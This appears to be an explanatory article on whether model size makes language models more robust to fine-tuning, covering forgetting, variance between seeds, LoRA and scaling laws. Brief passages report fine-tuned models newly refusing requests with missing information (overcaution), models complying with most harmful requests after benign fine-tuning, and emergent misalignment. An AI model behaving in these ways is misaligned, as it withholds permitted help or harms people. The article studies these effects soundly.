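# Model size and robustness to fine-tuning, and what it means for small models trained on narrow tasks

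## What it means for a model to be robust to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Organisations use it to fit a model to their own work, because training one from scratch costs far more. The extra training can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task. A model fine-tuned to label invoices may get worse at answering history questions, or comply with requests it used to refuse. A model is robust to fine-tuning if it gains the new skill and otherwise changes little.

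Practitioners often say that larger models are more robust in this sense. This claim is vague because it covers several kinds of damage, and because researchers compare models in different ways that can give opposite answers.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

A company might have 2,000 old support tickets, each pairing a customer's message with a good employee's reply, and want a model that drafts such replies. It is choosing between two open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. One has about 1 billion (1B) parameters, or adjustable weights, and the other has 8B. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B are examples.

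Both started with pretraining. The developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. At a loss of 3.2 nats, the right token gets a probability of very roughly 1 in 25. Each training step shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

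Fine-tuning on the tickets repeats this procedure with a much smaller and narrower set of text. If each step uses 8 tickets, one pass through all 2,000 takes 250 steps. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights. A rate that is too low barely changes how the model writes, while one that is too high can ruin the model.

In full fine-tuning every weight can move. The usual cheaper method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it:

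$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here r is the rank, which sets how thin A and B are, and α is a constant that scales their effect. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights, while A and B at rank 32 together hold about 262,000, or 1.6 percent as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA learns small and medium-sized datasets as well as full fine-tuning does if the user applies it to all layers and uses a learning rate about ten times higher. It also reports that LoRA takes about two-thirds of the computation.

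An adapter can do a lot of damage even if it adds few parameters. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) points out that the product BA has the same dimensions as the weight matrix W, so adding it can change every entry of W. The adapters in that paper amounted to less than 0.5 percent of the models' parameters, yet the models lost a large part of their general ability.

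The seed is another setting that matters, although its value is usually arbitrary. It is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the tickets and the starting values in A. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models.

### Four claims in one

"Larger models are more robust" can mean that their results vary less between runs. To test this, the company would train the 1B and 8B models ten times each on the same tickets, using a different seed each time, score every run on tickets held back from training, and compare the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. The spread matters because the company will deploy the model from only one run, and that run may be an unlucky one. Most studies treat the spread as noise. Riemer and colleagues, for instance, averaged seven seeds for every setting, which is the right way to estimate a typical effect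 but doesn't show how much the runs varied.

Robustness can also mean that the model forgets less, losing less of what it could do or predict before fine-tuning. The simplest way to measure forgetting is to compare average benchmark scores before and after, but a model that loses ten facts and gains ten others has the same score as a model that did not change. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore count a question as forgotten only if the model answered it correctly before training and incorrectly after. They separately count questions that went from incorrect to correct.

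Another measure is the rise in loss on pretraining text. A rise of 0.1 nats is hard to interpret, and it may not harm a weak model as much as a strong one, or the reverse. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) converts the rise into an equivalent reduction in pretraining data. A "compute multiplier" of 90 percent means that the fine-tuned model predicts general text only as well as if it had been pretrained on 10 percent fewer tokens. For the 1B Llama, which Meta pretrained on up to 9 trillion tokens, that would be equivalent to losing about 900 billion tokens of pretraining.

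None of these measures shows that the information has left the weights. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned on sequences from the same grammar with some rules deleted. The old behaviour faded fast, but the internal representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. The distinction may not matter much to the company, since customers see only the behaviour, but it matters more to anyone who hopes to recover what a model seems to have lost.

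A third meaning of robustness is that fine-tuning causes fewer new hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact. For example, the drafting model might include a 60-day refund period that the company does not offer. Both models made false statements before fine-tuning, so a fair test uses the same questions before and after to identify the new ones.

Finally, robustness can mean that fine-tuning changes the model's behavior less, including which requests it refuses, whether it attempts vague questions, and the length and tone of its replies. This is the hardest of the four meanings to score because some changes in behavior are intended. A support desk may want shorter replies, for example. Other changes are plainly bad. In the worst known cases, fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data leads the model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

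A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a single test can make it look more robust than it is. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models of 4B to 80B parameters on legal and medical data and tested them on 28 benchmarks. After legal training, the largest model, Qwen3 Next 80B, scored 0.4 percent higher on a standard knowledge test, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4 percent. Training the Gemma models on worked examples of legal tasks barely changed their hallucination and truthfulness scores, but the rate at which they attempted requests with some information missing fell by 55 percent because they had started to refuse instead.

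### How the comparison rule can decide the answer

Suppose the company has picked its measure. It still has to decide what to hold equal between the 1B and the 8B model.

The easiest choice is to train both models with the same recipe, meaning the same tickets, learning rate, LoRA rank and number of steps. Thede and colleagues used one fixed configuration for all their models. Riemer and colleagues picked their settings in preliminary runs on a 3B model and then applied them to models from 1.5B to 14B. But a recipe can suit one size better than another. When Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rate for 14 Llama and Qwen models, it found that the best value depended on the model's width, and that this dependence differed between the two families. A same-recipe test therefore measures the effect of size together with how well the recipe fits each size. The same LoRA rank can also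 make the trainable part a different share of each model. In Riemer and colleagues' experiments, with a rank of 32, the trainable part was 0.46 percent of the 1.5B model but only 0.22 percent of the 7B.

Tuning the recipe separately for each size removes that problem and is closer to what a careful engineer would do. But engineers normally tune for the new task, choosing the learning rate that gives the best ticket replies, for example, without considering forgetting. If the best rate for one model also causes a lot of forgetting, that model will look fragile.

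The remaining option is to compare models at equal performance on the new task. Marek and colleagues trained most of their models to a fixed loss on the new text, then measured how much the models had forgotten. This shows how much a model forgets in learning a given amount, which is arguably what robustness ought to mean. It also favours larger models, which usually start closer to the target and so need less training to reach it. That advantage could be seen as a distortion or as the very reason to use a larger model. In practice, though, few people would stop training an 8B model early because a 1B model could do no better. The method also needs a rule for models that never reach the target. Marek and colleagues stopped training after 100 passes through the data, and when they penalised forgetting heavily, some of their small models failed to reach the target.

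The choice of rule may well have mattered in these two studies. Riemer and colleagues used one recipe for all sizes and found more forgetting in larger models. Marek and colleagues found less forgetting in larger models when they compared models at equal performance on the new task that had started with the same pretraining loss. The studies also differ in model scale and training method, which could also explain the different results. Riemer and colleagues report how much each model learned, which allows a crude check of whether larger models forgot more because they learned more. Their 14B model gained 2.9 points on the new tasks, compared with 2.3 for the 1.5B, but lost more than twice as much general ability, so extra learning alone is unlikely to explain the extra forgetting.

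### Points, shares and final scores

Riemer and colleagues' figures also show how much the results depend on how one counts a loss. They fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on 1,000 examples of each of five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or composing a headline, which is close in scale to the company's 2,000 tickets. They measured general ability before and after fine-tuning as the average score on six benchmarks.

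| Model size | Score before | Points lost | Score after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.1 | 9.3 | 38.8 | 19% |
| 3B | 58.4 | 14.4 | 44.0 | 25% |
| 7B | 66.2 | 17.1 | 49.1 | 26% |
| 14B | 68.3 | 20.9 | 47.4 | 31% |

The 7B model lost 17.1 points and the 1.5B model lost 9.3, so the smaller model is more robust by points lost. But the 7B model still finished higher, at 49.1 compared with 38.8. The 7B is therefore the better choice for a company that needs general ability after fine-tuning, though the company would be running a 7B model with about the general ability of a 1.5B model that hasn't been fine-tuned. The 14B is a worse choice because it is larger and finished below the 7B.

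Larger models start with higher scores, so they have more points to lose. Measuring the loss as a share of the starting score adjusts for this. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) used this measure and found that the share grew with model size. The share also grows with size in the Qwen2.5 results, so the larger models are still less robust by this measure.

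It easily could have. Imagine that on a test with four options per question the 1B model falls from 40 to 32 percent and the 8B from 70 to 60. The 8B has lost more points (10 against 8) but a smaller share (14 percent against 20). And the share itself depends on where one puts zero, because blind guessing earns 25 percent on such a test. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either has the answer or guesses evenly among k options. The fraction of questions that it can really answer is then

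$$\frac{k \cdot \text{accuracy} - 1}{k - 1}$$

By this formula, the 1B model actually knew the answers to 20 percent of the questions before training and 9 percent after, so it lost more than half of what it knew. The 8B model went from 60 percent to 47, a loss of 22 percent of what it knew. The formula turns a modest difference between the two models into a large one. It also shows that a model that was guessing all along can seem robust because it had no knowledge to lose.

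The Qwen2.5 losses still grow with model size under a rough version of this correction, but less steeply. Three of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice tests on which guessing alone would contribute about 17 points to the average. As a share of the score above that level, the losses are 30, 35, 35 and 40 percent from the smallest model to the largest.

### Size is rarely the only difference

The company's two candidates differ in much more than size, which is a problem even with a perfect measure and a well-chosen rule. The most visible difference is in tokens per parameter, the amount of pretraining text divided by the number of parameters. Marek and colleagues put the best ratio for a fixed pretraining budget at 7 to 20. Developers go far beyond this with small models, because a small model trained for longer is cheap to run, and the ratio in released models reaches 60,000.

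| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23B | up to 9 trillion | about 7,300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | about 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1B | 2 trillion | about 2,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 14 trillion | about 520 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 1.17B | 28 trillion | about 24,000 |
| LFM2.5 2.6B | 2.69B | 34 trillion | about 12,600 |

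The Gemma figures come from Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), and the last two rows come from Liquid AI's model cards for *LFM2.5 1.2B Base* and *LFM2.5 2.6B Base*, which the company offers specifically for heavy fine-tuning. In all three families, the smaller model has the higher ratio. If long pretraining itself makes a model easier to damage, as some experiments suggest, then anyone comparing the 1B Llama with the 8B would attribute to size an effect that is partly due to pretraining.

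The two Llamas were also made differently. Meta created the 1B by pruning a larger network, or cutting parts out of it, and then trained it to match the output probabilities of its 8B and 70B models. Meta does not describe using such a teacher in its account of the 8B's pretraining. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, can also vary with size. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "Strong-to-Weak Distillation", in which larger models act as teachers for the lightweight models in that family. It is not obvious whether these differences raise or lower robustness, and comparing the finished models cannot separate their effects from those of size.

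Researchers can get around the problem by pretraining their own models for the comparison, usually very small ones because of the cost. They still have to choose what to hold fixed. If a 10-million-parameter model and a 40-million-parameter model train on the same text, the smaller one gets four times as many tokens per parameter. If they get the same number of tokens per parameter, the larger one trains on four times as much text and starts fine-tuning from a lower loss. In one experiment, Marek and colleagues stopped pretraining each model at the same loss, so the larger models trained on less text.

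## Repeated training runs: does variance shrink with size?

Larger models varied about as much as smaller ones, or more, in the experiments that most directly compare repeated fine-tuning runs. But those experiments used BERT, a family of models that Google released in 2018 and that developers fine-tune mainly to classify text. Its largest standard version has only 340 million parameters. For the models that people fine-tune now, there is little evidence on whether ten runs of an 8B model, for example, end closer together than ten runs of a 1B model, mostly because repeated runs are expensive.

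### What a new seed can change

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times across four tasks, varying only the random seeds within each task. Fine-tuning BERT adds a small output layer with random starting weights, here 2,048 of them. One seed set those weights and another set the order of the training data. They ran every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on three small datasets, and of 15 of each kind on a larger one.

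| Task | Training examples | Standard deviation of score (points) | With starting weights fixed | With data order fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST) | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

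Fixing only the seed for the starting weights, or only the seed for the data order, hardly narrowed the spread in scores, so the two matter about equally. The spread was more than twenty times wider on the small datasets than on the large one. Much of that came from failed runs, which scored about as well as a model that always gives the most common label.

Better training settings prevent many of these failures. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) traced the failures to gradients that vanish early in training, leaving the model almost unable to learn. It also found that runs with nearly the same training loss could differ in how well they handled new examples. The paper rejected two popular explanations, forgetting and small dataset size itself. But a small dataset does mean few training steps, and the suggested remedies include training for longer at a lower learning rate that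 rises gradually at the start.

Dodge and colleagues studied only one size of model. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, fine-tuned both BERT-base (110 million parameters) and BERT-large 1,000 times on MRPC. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Most of the BERT-base spread came from chance in which questions the test contained, so a run that looked good on this test would do little better than average on another. The BERT-large runs, however, differed in actual quality. This is evidence against the claim that larger models are more consistent. But Jordan classes the BERT-large case as pathological instability, and a training recipe that avoids failed runs might remove much of the gap.

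### Equal scores, different answers

Fine-tuning runs can have the same accuracy and still give different answers. Suppose the company from the previous section also wants to sort tickets into urgent and routine, and fine-tunes the same model twice. On 100 test tickets, run A gets tickets 1 to 10 wrong and run B gets tickets 11 to 20 wrong. Both are 90 percent accurate, so the standard deviation of their scores is zero, but they disagree on 20 tickets. The standard deviation would also be zero if both runs had made the same ten mistakes, and then they would agree on every ticket.

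Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, therefore recommend reporting more than the standard deviation. One of their measures is pairwise disagreement, the share of test items on which two runs differ, averaged over all pairs of runs. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, used a similar measure on five runs of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy averaged 85 percent with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but two runs disagreed on an average of 5.2 percent of the questions. On a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the standard deviation was 2.8 points and the disagreement was 21 percent.

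Scores stay steadier than answers because gains and losses cancel. Suppose a fraction ε of runs get question *i* wrong, and mistakes on different questions are independent of each other. Then the standard deviation of the score on a test of *n* questions is

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)}$$

Jordan checked this formula on 60,000 fully trained image classifiers. It predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual figure was 0.149. The formula implies that a longer test makes the score look more stable, even though the runs still disagree just as often on individual questions. If ε(1−ε) averages 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.2 points on 10,000 questions and 1.6 points on 200. A company that tests on 200 tickets will therefore see equally good runs differ by a point or two.

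### From BERT-mini to BERT-large

In the most careful study of model size and seeds, *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) compared models on individual answers. They pretrained BERT at five sizes, from BERT-mini (4 layers of width 256) to BERT-large (24 layers of width 1,024), using ten different seeds for each size. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each of three tasks, which gave them 50 fine-tuned models per size and task. Their main results are for MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

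This design makes it possible to divide the errors by cause. Let *c* be 1 if a run answers a given question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of an error, averaged over all seeds, splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[1-c] = (1-\mathbb{E}[c])^2 + \text{Var}_P\big(\mathbb{E}_F[c]\big) + \mathbb{E}_P\big[\text{Var}_F(c)\big]$$

P is the pretraining seed and F is the fine-tuning seed. The first term is large when the models get the question wrong whatever the seed. The second measures how much a question's success rate differs between pretrained models. The third measures how much the answer varies among fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model. For example, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if four out of five such runs are right, and zero if all five agree.

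| Model | Consistent error | Variance from pretraining seed | Variance from fine-tuning seed | Answers that differ between two fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 7.2% |
| Small | 0.179 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 7.2% |
| Medium | 0.157 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 8.0% |
| Base | 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 8.5% |
| Large | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 8.6% |

Variance from the fine-tuning seed rises by about a fifth from BERT-mini, the smallest model, to BERT-large, the largest, while variance from the pretraining seed falls by more than half. The total barely changes, from 0.053 to 0.050. But someone who downloads a single pretrained model faces only the fine-tuning variance, which is higher for BERT-large. That variance also makes up 27 percent of the remaining error for BERT-large, compared with 14 percent for BERT-mini.

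The small rise in fine-tuning variance is notable because larger models are more accurate, which would be expected to reduce variance. A perfect model would give the same answer every time. Zhong and colleagues also found higher fine-tuning variance in larger models on the other tasks. The fall in pretraining variance was less consistent across tasks, but *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) supports its direction. It found that larger models with different pretraining seeds became more alike again late in pretraining, while smaller ones never did.

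None of this shows in the overall MNLI score, whose standard deviation was 0.2 or 0.3 points at every size, close to what Jordan's formula gives for the roughly 9,800 test questions. The effect of size can thus depend on which variance is measured. On MNLI, which has a very large training set, greater size slightly increased disagreement on answers but not the spread of scores. On the much smaller MRPC, the larger model had the wider spread of scores.

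### Better on average, worse on some questions

Zhong and colleagues also asked whether the larger model was better on every question. One run of each size is not enough to tell, because results also vary with the fine-tuning seed. On 4.5 percent of questions, a BERT-large run was wrong and a BERT-base run was right, but two BERT-base runs with different seeds differed on about 8 percent.

They instead estimated how often each size gets each question right across all its runs, then looked for questions on which the larger model's rate was lower. To estimate how many such drops chance alone would produce, they compared two mixed groups, each containing half of the small models and half of the large ones. In the strictest version, 4.2 percent of questions showed a drop of at least 40 percentage points from BERT-mini to BERT-large, while chance alone would produce a drop that large on only about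 0.35 percent. The difference implies that BERT-large was worse on at least about 4 percent of the questions for reasons other than chance.

Some of those questions were mislabelled. The first author checked questions that BERT-mini nearly always got right and BERT-large nearly always got wrong, mixed with ordinary questions, without knowing which were which. The official answer was clearly correct for 66 percent of the former and 86 percent of the ordinary questions. Mislabelling therefore explains part of the effect, but BERT-large also did worse on many correctly labelled questions, and the researchers found no pattern in those.

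BERT-large is still about 10 points more accurate overall, because it improved on many more questions than it got worse on. A slightly looser version of the same method gives improvements on at least 21 percent of questions and declines on at least 6 percent. A company that replaces a small model with a larger one should expect fewer mistakes overall, but some new ones on tickets that the small model handled well.

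### Newer and larger models

Almost no recent study repeats fine-tuning with many seeds at several sizes within one modern model family. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes the general shortage of such comparisons to cost. Studies of model size often use a single training run per model. *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026) did so, and it also had only 54 test questions.

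The closest evidence is an older experiment by Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They took seven of Meta's OPT models, from 125M to 30B parameters and all pretrained on the same data, and fine-tuned each one ten times, with a different sample of 16 examples each time. Accuracy rose with size on two of three tasks, but results still varied widely between samples. The experiment provides little evidence on whether variation shrinks with size, because changing the random seed also changed which examples the model saw. A model that learns nothing can also produce very consistent results, and on the third task only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the most common answer.

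Several papers report the spread between training runs for individual models. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained a 60M model to write database queries, and *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) includes LoRA runs of Qwen3.5-0.8B on four reading and arithmetic tasks. *AQLoRA* (2026) covers the 1.3B phi-1.5 and Qwen2.5-7B. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, trained a 7B vision model to pick the one true statement about a picture. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a 36B Qwen model to reason in Greek.

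| Model | Runs per setting | Standard deviation (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60M model | 3 | 1.3 to 6.3 | *How Small Can You Go?* |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 3 | 0.9 to 1.6 | *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* |
| phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 6 | 0.22 to 0.25 | *AQLoRA* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 0.11 to 0.19 | *AQLoRA* |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 | 0.12 to 0.38 | Hoque and Hossain |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 | 4.4 | Kirouane and Petrocheilos |

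The spread seems to shrink up to 7B and then jump, but the tasks differ and most rows rest on only three runs, which is too little evidence for a trend. The spread also depends heavily on the training method. For the 60M model, the standard deviation was 6.3 points with LoRA at rank 2, 1.3 with LoRA at rank 32 and 0.8 with full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a fivefold difference in spread between LoRA and full fine-tuning, based on 15 seeds of each method on a classification task.

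In the Greek study, Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks comparing training data and recipes before they retrained one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. In the low-scoring run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 percent in the others, so formatting failures rather than worse reasoning may explain part of the drop. Other results barely changed between runs, and all three models reasoned in Greek at similar length. The model activates only about 4B of its 36B parameters for each token, and nobody knows whether that design makes seeds matter more.

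A large model can also be close to failure even when one run scores well. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped the labels on up to 40 percent of the training examples for a task of judging whether reviews are positive. In the main experiment, at 40 percent, accuracy fell from 91 to 76 percent for GPT-2 (124M), from 94 to 58 for Qwen2-0.5B, and only from 94 to 85 for Llama-2-7B. But three more Llama runs with different seeds at the same noise level scored 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2 percent. The average of all four Llama runs is 73 percent, slightly below GPT-2's single result. With clean labels, the three extra seeds all scored between 94.0 and 94.5 percent, so the flipped labels caused the large differences between seeds.

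Models' behavior also varies by seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B five times each on two harmless instruction datasets and gave them 440 harmful requests. After four passes through one dataset, the Llama model complied with 73 percent of the requests under one seed and 82 percent under another. Some of that gap comes from randomness in how models generate answers, since repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores. No gap in the main experiment was wider, and all of Mistral-7B's were smaller. This is consistent with larger models varying less, but comparing two models from different companies cannot establish that. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which became less likely to comply after fine-tuning, probably because OpenAI adds its own safeguards.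 Seeds can also affect emergent misalignment, the harmful behavior that sometimes follows training on narrow, flawed data.

### How many runs are enough

With only one training run per setting, a trend can appear by chance. In Hoque and Hossain's original runs, all with seed 42, the error rate fell from 4.9 percent with 2,000 training examples to 3.5 percent with 2,600. When they repeated each dataset size with three new seeds, the average error rate was 4.0 to 4.1 percent at every size. One step in the original trend had passed a significance test, but the test only accounted for chance in the choice of test questions and ignored random variation between training runs.

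Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the standard formula for the number of runs needed on each side of a comparison:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference to be detected. The constants give a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. With the study's σ of 4.4 points, detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs per side, which was more than the study could do. Detecting a 3.2-point effect would have taken about 40. The table applies the formula to that σ and to the range reported for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

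| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 runs per side | 5 | 2 |
| 1.6 | 54 | 14 | 4 |
| 4.4 | 407 | 102 | 26 |

The smallest numbers are optimistic because the formula treats σ as known, and three runs give a very poor estimate of it. The Greek study's estimate of 4.4 points has a 95 percent interval of 2.3 to 27.7. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the spread before choosing the final number. Using the same seeds in both conditions doesn't reliably reduce the number of runs needed. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, seeds that did well with LoRA tended to do slightly worse with full fine-tuning, so pairing them made the estimate of the difference less precise.

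Comparing two spreads takes more runs than most studies have. If the 1B model's standard deviation were twice the 8B's, the company would need roughly two dozen runs of each model to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. With three runs of each, one standard deviation would have to be more than six times the other to be statistically significant, and even then more runs might overturn the result. In *AQLoRA*, one method's variance was 71 times the other's after three seeds, which was significant by the usual test. The ratio fell to 1.9 after a fourth seed and 1.2 after six.

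These formulas also assume that results cluster around an average, which is false when some runs collapse. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that broken assumptions can make the estimated error rates wrong. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that scores can split into a high group and a low group, so that one run per size may show either smooth improvement or a sudden jump. In such cases the failure rate is the useful number. If one run in ten collapses, five runs have a 41 percent chance of including at least one collapse, and a 95 percent chance requires 29 runs.

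## Scaling laws for fine-tuning and forgetting

Researchers know more about how model size affects average results than about how it affects the spread between runs, because estimating an average takes fewer runs than comparing two spreads. Several groups have fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a result from quantities such as model size and the amount of data, to many training runs. These laws generally predict that larger models learn a new task better. The only one that covers both forgetting and model size also predicts that larger models forget less, but it was fitted to models of at most 1.27B parameters, which were pretrained on far less text per parameter than today's small models. Larger models also memorise more of their fine-tuning data word for word, which matters if the data is private.

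### Loss on the new task

If a loss is proportional to N^−α, where N is model size, every doubling of N cuts the loss by the same percentage. That cut is 29 percent if α is 0.5 and 7 percent if α is 0.1. No model predicts text perfectly, so the formulas add a constant, E, that remains however large the model gets. The percentages apply only to the part of the loss above E.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, pretrained models of 1B, 2B, 4B, 8B and 16B parameters. They fine-tuned them to translate from English into German or Chinese, and to summarise news articles in four languages. This formula fitted the test loss:

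$$L = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E$$

D is the number of fine-tuning examples. X is one other factor, which can be model size, the amount of pretraining text or the number of parameters that the fine-tuning method adds. The remaining symbols are constants fitted for each task and method. Because the formula multiplies a power of X by a power of D, doubling model size cuts the loss above E by the same percentage whether there are 10,000 examples or 100,000.

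The experiments compared full fine-tuning, LoRA at rank 4, and prompt tuning, which freezes the model and trains 100 vectors placed in front of every input.

| Task | Method | Exponent for model size (α) | Exponent for fine-tuning data (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Full | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| | LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 |
| | Prompt | 0.40 | 0.051 |
| English to Chinese | Full | 0.34 | 0.14 |
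| | LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 |
| | Prompt | 0.33 | 0.015 |
| Summarisation | Full | 0.24 | 0.087 |
| | LoRA | 0.11 | 0.030 |
| | Prompt | 0.10 | 0.025 |

Model size has a larger exponent than fine-tuning data in every row. With LoRA on English to German, doubling the model cuts the loss above E by 22 percent, while doubling the fine-tuning data cuts it by 5.5 percent. Matching the gain from doubling the model would take about 22 times as many examples. Pretraining data also had lower exponents than model size, from 0.07 to 0.21. Raising the LoRA rank made almost no difference.

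The law predicted the 16B models poorly in some cases, especially with LoRA and prompt tuning on English-to-Chinese translation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unstable pretraining of the 16B model and to fitting the law on only four model sizes. They also chose the learning rate and batch size on the 1B model and used the same values at every size, which may have hurt the larger models' performance.

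Newer models show the same general pattern. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B and Llama models from 1B to 8B on 5,000 examples of each of four business tasks. In both families, the best loss fell with every increase in size on every task. Qwen and Llama models of similar size reached similar losses. LoRA achieved a median of 98 percent of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

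O'Neill and colleagues also studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One with 30B total parameters and 3.3B active per token reached about the same loss as an ordinary 8.5B model. The effective size of such models seems to lie between their active and total parameter counts.

Their best LoRA learning rate was 0.001 at every size, unlike in the Thinking Machines experiments, where it depended on the model's width. But larger models were more sensitive to errors in the learning rate. At three times the best rate, Llama 3.1 8B ended up worse than before fine-tuning in all 16 runs, and most of the other unstable runs also involved larger models. A same-recipe comparison with a poorly chosen learning rate could therefore make a large model look fragile.

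### Choosing among released models

Size predicts performance after fine-tuning much less well when the candidate models come from different developers. In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 30 released models, from 100M to 7B parameters, on up to 1.6 million examples, searching for good training settings for each model. The correlation between size and performance after fine-tuning was −0.21 on a mixed set of instructions, 0.36 on translation and −0.24 on summarisation. On translation, picking the largest model would have given a result only 22.5 percent of the way from the worst to the best.

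This doesn't contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues, who built all their models with the same recipe. The 30 models differed in architecture, pretraining text and prior instruction training, and those differences mattered more than size. The close match between Qwen3 and Llama suggests that size may be a better guide among more recent models, but that compares only two families.

Lin and colleagues therefore left model size out of their formula and fitted it to each model separately:

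$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

D is again the number of fine-tuning examples, and B sets the starting loss. The new term, D_l, represents what the model already learned about the task in pretraining. It explains why the first few hundred examples often seem to help little. Suppose D_l is 100 and β is 0.5. A hundred examples raise the denominator from 100 to 110 and cut the loss above E by only 9 percent. Ten thousand examples raise it to 200 and cut that loss in half. With more examples, the curve approaches an ordinary power law.

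Small trials can be misleading for this reason. In one of the paper's examples, a 256M model looked best on small samples of the data, but a 124M model beat it after training on the full set. The researchers' selection method fine-tunes each candidate on several small samples, each half the size of the one before. It then fits a line to the results from the larger samples, where the power law holds, and extends it to the full dataset. With only 1/512 of the data, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true results. Using such a small fraction is practical only for large datasets, since 1/512 of 2,000 support tickets is about four tickets.

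### A law for forgetting

The laws above cover only the new task. The main evidence on how forgetting scales with model size comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models, of 41M, 109M, 334M, 665M and 1.27B parameters, on roughly 100 tokens of web text per parameter. They then fully fine-tuned each on text from 12 domains, such as arXiv papers, emails and computer code.

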